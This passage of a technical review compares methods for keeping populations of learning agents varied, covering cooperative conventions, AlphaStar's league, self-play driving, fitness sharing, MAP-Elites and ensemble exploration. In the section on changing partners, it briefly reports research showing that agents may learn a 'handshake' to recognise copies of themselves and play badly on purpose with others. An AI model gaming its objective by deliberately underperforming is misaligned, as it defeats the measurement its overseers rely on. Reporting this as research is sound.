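To test this, the researchers added noise to each trained controller until half of the noisy copies failed. In the median setting, the evolution strategy's network withstood 3.9 times as much noise as PPO's. The share of noisy copies that solved both the current task and the next one correlated strongly with the overall score (rank correlation 0.77). A method that averages everything into one network was therefore the best at keeping old skills while learning new ones, so a population of separate individuals is not the only source of robustness.

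A toy problem with two alternating tasks shows why separate individuals can be a disadvantage. The best weights for the two tasks overlap on a small plateau, where every network scores equally well on both. The evolution strategy found the plateau and stayed there. The genetic algorithm also found it, but ended there in only 1 of 24 runs. Selection has no effect when all scores are equal, so the population drifted until a change of task pulled it towards the peak of one task.

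The argument about shared fate does apply to the evolution strategy. When the researchers reversed the actions in two tasks, swinging a jointed pendulum upwards and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strategy learned one order of the actions but never the other. After a switch, its noisy copies all failed about equally, so selection had almost no differences to use. Only the genetic algorithm fully learned both orders in both tasks.

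PBT-PPO had the best overall score among the gradient methods in eight settings, but this is weak evidence for populations because its members became near copies of one another within a few tasks. Sharing one budget among the eight learners helped, because each made only an eighth as many updates as a single PPO learner. PPO gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks as it trains, and fewer updates delay the loss. This explanation was tested by giving a single PPO learner an eighth of the usual updates. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network, 1 is the score of the best method compared, and "kept" is the return on a task after training on the next.

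| Method | Pendulum: learned | Pendulum: kept | Car: learned | Car: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all updates | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| PPO, an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| PBT-PPO | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Copying did help on the running robot HalfCheetah, where an eighth of the updates is too few to learn the task. With reversed actions, PBT-PPO reached a learning accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the single learner with an eighth of the updates.

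The clearest benefit of variety came from DeepSea, a task in which an agent descends a grid of twelve rows and earns a reward only in the bottom right corner. It must choose the correct action at all twelve steps, which random play does once in 4,096 attempts. Each new task changes which action moves right in each square, so the old solution stops working and the score doesn't help the agent find the new one.

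In one version of the genetic algorithm, Nisioti and colleagues rewarded novelty by keeping a weak member if no better one behaved like it. With this rule, the best member found the new solution after 57% of the switches, compared with 11% under the ordinary genetic algorithm.

Variety alone doesn't explain that result. PBT-PPO had the most varied population on DeepSea. Two of its members chose different actions in 42% of test situations, compared with 25% for the novelty version. Yet the novelty version's best member earned about twice the return of PBT-PPO's best. Most paths through the grid earn nothing, so members can easily differ in ways that don't matter, as with the idle footballer in Fu and colleagues' example.

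However, the novelty rule made the averaged network worse in five of seven settings, because the members had found different solutions. An engineer who uses the rule has to test the members after each change and pick the best one.

### When the partner changes

Some tasks require a controller to work with a partner it has never encountered. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, but either habit fails if only one of them has it.

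*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) calls such a joint way of acting a convention and distinguishes two scores. The *self-play* score J(A, A) measures how well controller A does with a copy of itself. The *cross-play* score J(A, B) + J(B, A) measures how well A and B do together, with each taking each role in turn. In the corridor, each habit has a perfect self-play score, but the two habits together have a cross-play score of zero.

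Cloning keeps this weakness from showing up in the fitness scores. Once one lineage has taken over, every member shares its convention, so any pair drawn from the population works well together. The scores rise, but they don't measure how well the controller would work with an outsider.

Researchers have studied the problem mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents trained by self-play and by population-based training. The agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a model that imitates human players.

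*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes some of the habits behind such failures. A self-play agent may use only one of the cooking pots and stand waiting at it when its human partner fills the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents from self-play and from population-based training learned to carry soup in only one direction. In another kitchen, they put onions in the pot but never delivered the finished soup.

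*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which avoids this by training an agent with a pool of varied partners. The first stage trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from its own random seed, so they settle on different conventions. The method saves each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end, which gives 96 partners of very different skill without extra training. In the second stage, a new agent learns to play with all of them. The partners' weights stay frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

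The researchers also tried a pool without the earlier checkpoints, and a pool in which the networks differed in size and in whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups the pair delivered per game.

| Test partner | Full method | Full method, varied networks | No earlier checkpoints | No earlier checkpoints, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
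| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints in its training pool, the agent delivered less than half as many soups with the model of human players, even though the pool still held 32 separate lineages that had never copied one another. Separate ancestry was not enough because the 32 finished agents were all experts, and an agent that has met only experts has never learned what to do when its partner is slow or stands in the way.

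In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than teams with self-play agents, agents from a jointly trained population, or agents trained alongside a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot about 55% of the time, close to the human rate, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

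Zhao and colleagues use fewer partners and make each one more varied. Their method, Maximum Entropy Population-based training, measures variety by averaging the members' action probabilities in a situation and taking the entropy of the average:

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s)

population entropy = −Σ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s)

Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that member i chooses action a in situation s, and n is the number of members. During training, a member that takes action a earns the ordinary reward plus −α log π̄(a | s), where α sets the size of the bonus. An action the population takes 5% of the time earns a bonus of 3.0α, and one it takes 90% of the time earns 0.1α.

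Population entropy takes little compute, but it doesn't distinguish members that behave differently from members that act at random. Two members that always make opposite choices have the same population entropy as two identical members that each choose at random between the same two options. In one kitchen, the entropy reached 1.791, the maximum possible with six actions, with the two largest bonuses, so those partners were probably acting almost at random. Such partners may still be useful, since Fictitious Co-Play's untrained checkpoints also act more or less at random, but they no longer represent distinct ways to cook.

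In the second stage, the new agent plays more often with partners it does badly with. Zhao and colleagues rank the partners from easiest to hardest and choose each with probability proportional to its rank raised to the power β. With five partners and β = 1, the hardest gets a third of the games and the easiest a fifteenth. Without this rule, the agent can raise its average score by playing better with easy partners and ignoring the difficult ones.

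When paired with a model of human players, the method beat self-play, population-based training (PBT) and Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens. With real people, it did best on average and about as well as two humans together. But the comparison used only ten separately trained agents for Fictitious Co-Play, while Strouse and colleagues had used 32, and Zhao and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play improves with more agents. Their result therefore shows that the entropy bonus makes a small pool more useful, but not which method is better at full size. The scores of humans paired with self-play and PBT agents also came from the earlier 2019 study.

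Every partner in both pools learns to earn the same reward, so neither pool includes partners with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. All the fully trained partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool therefore make onion soup. If a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with this pool spoils it. Using different seeds and skill levels only adds partners that make onion soup in different ways.

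Rewarding each agent for a high self-play score and a low cross-play score is a direct way to train partners with incompatible conventions, but it can also fail. Loo and colleagues report that agents may learn a "handshake", a signal they use to detect whether the partner is a copy, and play badly on purpose when it is not. These agents score low in cross-play but may still share the same convention.

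### When the opponent changes

In competition, a uniform population can be taken over by any strategy that beats the one its members all play. Suppose every member plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A mutant that plays paper wins every game and takes over. Scissors can then replace paper, and rock can replace scissors. Each new champion beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but after three takeovers every member plays rock again.

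Ranking members by their matches against each other doesn't measure how they would do against outsiders. In rock-paper-scissors, once every member plays paper, every match between them is a draw and they all have the same fitness, but an outsider playing scissors would beat them all.

One answer is to keep old versions as opponents, an idea called fictitious play that dates from the early 1950s. Suppose the past opponents are one rock and one paper. Paper beats the first and draws with the second, so it is the best reply. Scissors becomes better only after the record holds more papers. The replies keep changing, but over time the record approaches a third of each move, and no single move has an advantage against that mixture. Strouse and colleagues named their cooperative method after fictitious play.

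Training against a single opponent fails in the same way in richer games. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained against only one fixed opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained with self-play. The researchers had hoped that practice inside a learned, partly random simulation of the game would prepare the agent for new strategies, but concluded that it did not.

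*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes more varied training. Each agent played against a pool of up to 25 opponents with frozen weights, with one chosen at random for each episode. A new model joined the pool every 1,000 episodes. The team first trained three agents with distinct styles this way. They then filled a new pool with saved versions of all three and trained a fourth agent from scratch against it, so that it faced several kinds of skilled opponent from the start.

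AlphaStar, the program with which DeepMind reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, did this on a far larger scale. Its "league" contained frozen copies of past agents and twelve agents still in training, which had different jobs:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races, had to be good against everyone. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league.
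- Three *main exploiters* played mainly against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* played against the whole league, looking for strategies that nobody in it could handle.

For games against past players, a main agent met opponent B with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is its chance of beating B and k sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With k = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If the main agent forgot how to beat an old strategy, it therefore began to face that strategy more often again. Zhao and colleagues adapted their preference for difficult partners from this rule.

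An exploiter may lose to most of the league and still be valuable because it beats the leader. Truncation selection on average win rate would overwrite it. AlphaStar's designers protected exploiters by giving them a different measure of success and keeping frozen copies of them after their training ended. They also periodically reset exploiters to a network trained on human games, which stopped them from all drifting towards the main agents' style. The league trained for 44 days and collected almost 900 players, so this protection took a lot of compute.

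A population can stay useful without such elaborate roles. In the same year, DeepMind used population-based training to teach 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooter Quake III. Each game drew teammates and opponents from the whole population, so agents regularly played with and against others. Strouse and colleagues note that agents trained this way could cooperate with humans in competitive team games but not in purely cooperative ones like Overcooked. A likely reason is that rival teams exploit predictable habits, whereas agents in a purely cooperative game can score well by sharing them.

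### One network under varied conditions

The strongest evidence against the simple claim that uniform populations are brittle comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a single network of six million weights in a simulator called GigaFlow. The network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, so the population had no diversity in ancestry or weights.

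The network's behaviour varied because each road user received different inputs. At the start, the simulator gave each one a vehicle type and random reward weights, which determined the penalties for colliding, running a red light or leaving its lane. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The network could read these values only for the road user it was controlling, so every driver had to cope with neighbours whose intentions it couldn't know. The simulator also stretched, sheared and flipped its eight maps and added noise to what the drivers observed.

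Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers then ran the network on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the best earlier system on each benchmark, although those systems were trained or designed for that benchmark. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents.

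The growth model requires copies that act differently under a shared risk, and GigaFlow gets such copies from one network by changing the network's inputs. GigaFlow also resembles Fictitious Co-Play, since its network trains among neighbours that behave in many ways, including badly.

Later papers question how varied GigaFlow's training was. *TerraZero* (2026) credits GigaFlow with policies that withstand unfamiliar conditions, but notes that it trained only on synthetic maps and that its agents all moved in similar ways. *SHRED* (2026) objects that vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians shared one model of motion and one way of choosing destinations, and gives each type its own.

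Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method to train two smaller networks of about 600,000 weights on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. On CARLA's main test routes, their networks had driving scores of 30 and 29, against 93 for GigaFlow. The networks differed from GigaFlow in size, training maps and amount of experience, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

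One of their changes isolates the value of variety. At first, every simulated car responded to the controls in the same way, and the trained networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers then multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and networks trained this way could drive in CARLA.

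Sisask and colleagues also measured how much the random reward weights varied the cars' driving. Cars with a very small penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. Collisions showed a similar pattern, and in 49% of them at least one of the cars had a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range. Much of the variation in the weights therefore had little effect on driving, and a small minority of reckless drivers created much of the danger that the others learned from.

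Their networks had also come to rely on other drivers' cooperation. Sometimes a car pulled out to pass another while a third approached from the front. Both the passing car and the oncoming one braked in time, and then neither moved again. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this kind of problem as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because policies that only maximise reward can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate with people.

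A test at intersections in Tartu shows such a drift. It consisted of 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, where a line on the road meant the side-road car had to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome only once. Two copies of the network can drive safely by that custom, but a human on the main road would not expect the other car to pull out.

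## Methods that keep a population varied, and their costs

The standard selection loop ranks members by fitness alone, lets each one compete with all the others, and removes the lowest-ranked. Each of these rules helps copies of one member spread. To keep the population varied, an engineer can change the score, which members compete with each other, or which ones to remove.

### Scores that reward being different

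*Fitness sharing*, which dates from 1987, makes similar members split their fitness:

shared fitness of member i = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(Δᵢⱼ)

sh(Δ) = 1 − (Δ/σ)^α if Δ is below σ, and 0 otherwise

Here fᵢ is the ordinary fitness, Δᵢⱼ is the distance between members i and j, σ is the radius within which members count as similar, and α sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. The sum includes the member itself, so a member with no neighbours within σ has a sum of 1 and keeps its full fitness.

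Fitness sharing divides each member's score by the number of members similar to it, including itself. Eight exact clones that score 100 are each reduced to 12.5, so a lone member that scores 60 ranks above them. Selection stops favoring one solution over another when their shared scores are equal. In a population of 40 with two distant solutions that score 100 and 60, this happens when 25 members have the first and 15 have the second, because 100/25 and 60/15 are both 4. Without sharing, the better solution would take all 40 places.

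*Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions* (Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha, 2024) uses sharing in a simulated swarm of 100 to 200 agents. Each agent has a small network that reads the positions of its six nearest neighbours and chooses a direction, and its fitness is how close it stays to them. Every 300 steps, the program breeds the fitter agents and replaces the least fit with the offspring. Average fitness rose throughout training, but average shared fitness rose at first and then levelled off, which Giardini and colleagues interpret as the agents becoming alike. Sharing then made unusual agents more likely to breed, until this pressure balanced the selection for high fitness.

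Δ is the distance between two networks' weights, and σ was set to 0.38 times the average distance in the population. If every distance halved, σ would halve as well and no agent's penalty would change, so the rule discourages clusters but not an even contraction of the whole population. Two networks that computed the same function with their hidden units in a different order would also count as different.

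*Novelty search* drops fitness altogether. Its score is

novelty of member i = average distance from bᵢ to its k nearest neighbours

where bᵢ is a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that records what the member did, such as where a robot stopped. In a maze whose most direct route ends in a dead end, a fitness based on distance to the goal draws the whole population into that dead end. Under novelty search, each further robot that stops there scores close to zero. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that the method can beat ordinary selection on such deceptive problems but does not work well when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

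Many researchers add novelty to the reward, with a weight λ. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues tested one such mixture, NSR-ES, in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In one task, a point earns more reward the closer it gets to a goal behind a wall. Running straight into the wall scores −800, and going round it scores above −600. With five members, neither NSR-ES nor a plain evolution strategy got past the wall. On four standard locomotion tasks, NSR-ES failed to train. It often did well early on and then abandoned good behaviours because they were no longer new. Members can also cycle, each moving to the region another has just left. However, a novelty rule helped the genetic algorithm of Nisioti and colleagues on DeepSea, where the old solution stops working after every switch.

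### Determinants and duplicates

Parker-Holder and colleagues propose a score for the whole population at once, Diversity via Determinants (DvD). The program records the actions that each policy takes in the same sample of situations. It then computes the similarity of every pair,

k(i, j) = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2l²)

where φᵢ is member i's list of actions and l sets how far apart two lists must be to count as different. The similarity is 1 for identical behaviour and falls towards 0. The similarities form a square matrix K, and the population trains to maximise

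sum of the members' returns + λ det K

With two members, det K = 1 − k². It is close to 1 for unrelated policies, 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9, and 0 when they behave identically. With three members whose similarities are a (members 1 and 2), b (1 and 3) and c (2 and 3),

det K = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

If members 1 and 2 behave identically, then a = 1 and b = c, so the determinant is 1 + 2b² − 1 − 2b² = 0 and the population gets no bonus, however member 3 behaves.

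The average distance between members misses duplicates. Suppose one number between 0 and 10 describes each member's behaviour, and l is 5.

| Members' behaviour | Mean pairwise distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.7 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

Mean distance can even rise when a duplicate replaces a distinct member. In an example from the paper, five policies are equally good, each a pair of moves: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A population with one member at each has a mean distance of 1.93. Replacing the member at (0, 0) with a second copy of (1, 1) raises the mean to 2.05 but reduces the determinant to zero.

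DvD also adjusts λ during training, trying 0 and 0.5 and increasingly using whichever has tended to raise the reward. On the simulated humanoid, five agents trained for a million steps in total, over seven seeds. The median best agent scored 6,091 with DvD, 5,654 with five agents and no diversity term, and 5,727 with a single agent. Standing still earns about 5,000, so the differences are larger than they look. On the wall task, DvD succeeded with all ten seeds.

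Cloning works against this score. Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024), in *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when population-based training copies one network over another, the determinant drops to zero and the gradient calculation can fail, because it needs the inverse of K. They replace K with

βK + (1 − β)I

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, two clones have a determinant of 0.19 instead of 0. This repairs the arithmetic, but it can't by itself separate exact clones. The similarity curve is flat where two policies coincide, so the clones get no push apart until their own training has made them slightly different.

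### Islands and crowding

Members can also keep the ordinary score but compete with fewer rivals. In an *island model*, the population splits into groups:

```
every round:
    each island scores, removes and copies among its own members
every m rounds:
    each island sends a copy of its best member to the next island,
    where it replaces the worst
```

With truncation at 20%, a clear leader fills a single population of 40 in about seven rounds. If the 40 are split into a ring of four islands that exchange members every 20 rounds, the leader's copies reach the last island at round 60 and fill it by about round 65. If the islands exchange members every round, the takeover needs only about eight rounds, so the delay comes almost entirely from rare migration. The drawback is faster drift inside each island. Noise alone leaves ten members with one ancestor after about 32 rounds, so islands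 mostly preserve one lineage each.

The groups with different selection intervals in MF-PBT are also islands. *Improving Neuroevolution Using Island Extinction and Repopulation* (2020) adds a rule for emptying and refilling islands, to deal with groups that get stuck on a poor solution.

*Crowding* makes similar members compete with each other without dividing the population into fixed groups. In one common form, a new member competes only with the existing member most similar to it, and takes its place by scoring higher. A peon that goes around the enemy to the left can therefore replace another left-going peon but not a right-going one, even if going left scores higher.

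Some programs save comparisons by searching only a small random sample for the member most similar to a newcomer, so they can miss it. Suppose left-going peons hold four of 40 places and the sample has three members. The chance that the sample contains no left-going peon is (36 × 35 × 34)/(40 × 39 × 38), or 72%, in which case a left-going newcomer competes with an unrelated member. Comparing the newcomer with all 40 members avoids this error.

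### A map of elites

MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) keeps a population varied by making members compete only with others that behave similarly. The user chooses a few descriptors of behaviour and divides their range into cells, and each cell keeps the best member found so far with that behaviour.

```
put some random networks into the map
repeat:
    parent ← the occupant of a randomly chosen filled cell
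    child ← a randomly changed copy of the parent
    b ← the child's behaviour;  p ← its score
    if cell b is empty, or its occupant scores less than p:
        the child takes cell b
```

In MAP-Elites, the map is the population, and a weak member in an unusual cell stays until a better one that behaves the same way replaces it. A child may land in a different cell from its parent, so a discovery in one part of the map can improve another part. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, although they describe their own experiments as preliminary.

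Keeping the best agent, or elite, in each cell of a behaviour map protects variety of behaviour but not of ancestry, because one founder's descendants can spread from cell to cell until they occupy the whole map. Variety of weights may also be low. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that good solutions have much in common, so the elites probably cluster in one part of weight space even when their behaviours vary widely. They used this to search with fewer evaluations, because the location of one elite helps predict the locations of others.

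### The robot that recovered from damage

The best-known use of such a map is in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which describes each gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each share can take five values, so the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites searched in simulation for the fastest gait in each cell and filled about 13,000 of them.

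They then damaged the physical robot. It tried the gait that the map rated fastest, measured its speed, and adjusted the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a tested gait reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. The robot didn't need to diagnose the damage.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found from the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
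| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot recovered in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Without the map, the same kind of trial-and-error search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no working controllers. The map made recovery quick, and a population of clones of the fastest gait could not have supplied such a map. When the robot had lost a leg, the gaits that still worked were mostly those that had used that leg least, and many of these would have ranked low on an undamaged robot.

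### Quality-diversity search since then

MAP-Elites belongs to a family of methods called quality-diversity search. Some newer methods in this family, such as QD-PG and PGA-MAP-Elites, combine the map with gradient training because random mutation needs a lot of experience. Others, such as AURORA, learn the descriptors during the search.

Learned descriptors are a poor fit for a grid, because the user has to fix its limits in advance. Some cells may also be unreachable, and they waste places in the population. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, replace the grid with a score:

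1. For each member, find all members with higher fitness.
2. Measure the distance in behaviour to each of them.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest. The fittest member of all gets an infinite score.

The program keeps the members with the highest scores. An invented population of five illustrates the effect, with k = 1 and each member's behaviour described by one number.

| Member | Behaviour | Fitness | Nearest fitter member | Score |
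|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | none | infinite |
| B | 0.1 | 95 | A | 0.1 |
| C | 5 | 60 | B | 4.9 |
| D | 5.2 | 40 | C | 0.2 |
| E | 9 | 20 | D | 3.8 |

If three places are available, truncation by fitness keeps A, B and C. Dominated Novelty Search drops B, which is nearly as good as A but adds nothing new, and keeps A, C and E.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared Dominated Novelty Search with three other methods, using ten seeds and two measures. Coverage is the share of behaviours for which a method finds a member, and the quality-diversity score is the total fitness of those members. Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites on a walking robot and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, where many cells of the MAP-Elites grid are unreachable. Without the obstacles, the grid suits the task, and the two methods performed about equally well. In a maze, the researchers described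 each robot by up to 30 points along its path, or 60 numbers. A regular grid with five values per number would need about 10⁴² cells. Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites in every version of the maze.

These measures reward a varied collection, so they don't show which method finds the best single controller. The user still has to set k and needs a measure of distance between behaviours, although the paper describes the method as free of parameters that need tuning. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) searches for the competition rule automatically.

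### Removing the oldest

Selection can also stay varied if poor scores are not what ends a member's life. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, removed members by age. Their population held 100 designs for image-recognition networks:

```
repeat:
    pick 25 members at random; the most accurate is the parent
    child ← a slightly changed copy of the parent's design
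    train the child from scratch and score it
    add the child; remove the oldest member
```

The usual alternative to removing the oldest member is to remove the worst of the 25 sampled, which lets a member with a lucky score stay for the whole search. The top member is in the sample, and so becomes the parent, with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. Over a search of 20,000 designs, a lucky design that stayed on top would have about 4,400 children. With removal by age, it stays for 100 rounds and has about 22 children. Its descendants last only if they also train well, and a lucky design's descendants usually don't.

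In small experiments, removal by age did better than removal by fitness for most combinations of population size and sample size. It also did better in an artificial task where the only difficulty was noise, as Real and colleagues had predicted. The full search produced a classifier with a 3.34% error rate on the CIFAR-10 photographs, against 3.41% for the best earlier design of similar size. That comparison tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the removal rule contributed.

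Removing members by age does little to stop a lineage that is really better from taking over. If its children inherit its lead, they fill the population in little more than 100 rounds. The rule is also less useful in ordinary population-based training, which rescores every member each round. Lucky scores last longest where a program stores them, as in the cells of a MAP-Elites map or the saved checkpoints of PBPT.

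### Removing almost everyone

*Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) applies a harsher rule, extinction, to simulated robots. Each niche is a square of the floor where a robot can end its run, and each holds a limited number of members. Every few hundred generations, the program picks five occupied niches at random and deletes all members outside them. The survivors' descendants then refill the emptied niches.

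The extinction spares five niches regardless of skill, which favours lineages that spread quickly. A lineage that occupies 5% of the niches has a 23% chance of surviving, and one that occupies 20% has a 67% chance. After several extinctions, the remaining lineages should be those whose mutations produce many different behaviours. The researchers call this ability evolvability, and estimate it by making 200 mutants of a network and counting the different squares they reach.

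One study evolved controllers for a wheeled robot in a maze and for a two-legged walker, with 60 runs per condition. Extinctions every 300, 600 or 900 generations, or at random intervals, all raised evolvability compared with a control without extinctions. Performance improved less consistently, and only the 600-generation interval beat the control significantly on both tasks. The best walker came from the runs with extinctions every 300 generations and walked almost twice as far as the best control walker.

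Extinction makes the population far less varied in the short term and can remove the best controller, so an engineer who uses it should save the best members elsewhere. It also helps only if the survivors have enough time to spread before the next extinction, which is easier with small evolved networks than with networks that train for hours.

Only new founders can add lineages to a population. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu, 2026) replaces members that stop improving with newly generated ones instead of copies of the leaders. Its members are candidate answers to graph problems, not controllers, but IPBT's partial restarts apply a similar idea to learners.

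### What the variety costs

The biggest drawback of these methods is the compute they spend on members that will never be the best. The robot's map took 40 million simulated trials, about two weeks on one computer, or roughly 3,100 trials for each gait it kept. MAP-Elites chooses parents at random from the map, so only about one offspring in 13,000 came from the fastest gait once the map was full. The compute was worth spending because the robot needed the whole map later. An engineer who wants one fast gait for an undamaged robot would spend most of it on gaits that nobody will use.

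Descriptors take human effort because someone has to decide which differences matter. A bad choice fills the population with agents that differ in unimportant ways, as with the idle footballer. The choice may matter less when the descriptors only need to spread out the search. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they drew six descriptors at random from a list of 63, although people had written the list. DvD avoids choosing descriptors by hand because it compares actions, but agents can act differently and still produce the same outcome.

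Variety can also lower the reward. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a simulated dogfight, where an aircraft has to keep a scripted opponent in its sights. They trained five members with each method, using five seeds. A map of 100 cells recorded how the members used two of the controls.

| Method | Best member's reward | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 968 | 20.2 |
| DvD | 575 | 33.0 |
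| Phasic Diversity Optimization | 972 | 50.8 |

DvD filled more cells than population-based training, but its best member scored 41% lower. Phasic Diversity Optimization, introduced in the same paper, separates training for reward from the search for diversity. Members train on reward alone. The program then copies good members from an archive, uses the determinant to push the copies apart, and adds a copy to the archive only if it fills an empty cell or beats the occupant. A copy that fails this test wastes compute but doesn't damage a good member. However, more rounds of pushing copies apart lowered the score of the worst members.

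The best member's reward was 972, against 968 with population-based training, a negligible gain. In this task, variety was harmless at best for an engineer who needs only one agent. On the humanoid, DvD's variety helped, probably because the population had to escape an easy but poor solution, standing still.

### The curse of diversity

Varied members can also learn badly from one another. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, compared a single agent with groups of ten agents that share a replay buffer, using the same network size and total amount of data, on 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. In each group, one agent plays each episode and all ten train on the resulting data.

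The individual members did worse than the single agent on most of the games and on three of the four robot tasks. Earlier papers often missed this because they reported only how the group did when it acted jointly, by majority vote or by averaging actions, which often made up for the loss. Selection, however, needs good individuals because it copies single members rather than the group's joint decision.

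Lin and colleagues traced the members' weaker performance to the source of their data. Each member generates only a tenth of the data it learns from, and the other members generate the rest. A member that overrates an action may therefore never take it, and so may never discover the error. To test this, they trained two agents on the same data, with one playing 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that played less did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between the single agent and the members of the group, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

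Even good data can be hard to learn from if it comes from a policy that behaves differently. This may be one reason why five agents without a diversity term did slightly worse than one agent on DvD's humanoid task. Ordinary population-based training avoids this problem because each member usually learns from its own episodes. Vincent and colleagues found a different problem, in which weak members fill the buffer with poor data.

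The obvious remedies had drawbacks. A larger replay buffer helped on two robot tasks but in few of the Atari games tested. Using fewer agents or having their networks share layers improved the individual agents but made them more alike, so voting among them helped less. Cloning should also reduce the harm from learning on other members' data, since a recent clone's data is almost the member's own.

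Their remedy, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), keeps the members different but makes each one learn to predict the others' values. Member i gets one output for each member j and trains it with

Qᵢʲ(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄ⱼʲ(s′, a′ⱼ)

where a′ⱼ is the action that member j would take next and Q̄ⱼʲ is a frozen copy of member j's own estimate. Member i uses only its own output, Qᵢⁱ, to improve its policy. The other outputs make the shared layers of its network describe situations in ways that are useful for several policies.

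On the humanoid with a small buffer, CERL cut the gap between the single agent and the average member from about 3,000 points to about 500. On the Atari network, CERL added at most 5% more weights and little running time. It still needs a separate network for each member, which takes a lot of computing resources when the networks are very large.

### Choosing a method

The right remedy depends on what has become uniform. An engineer can check this with little effort by using the copying log to see which lineages survive and testing members on the same situations to see whether they behave alike.

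| What is going wrong | Methods that suit it | Methods that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages disappear because scores are noisy | A t-test before copying, or islands | Removal by age, which ends lineages too |
| One early leader fills the population | Islands with rare migration, or crowding | More members, which delay takeover by only a round or so |
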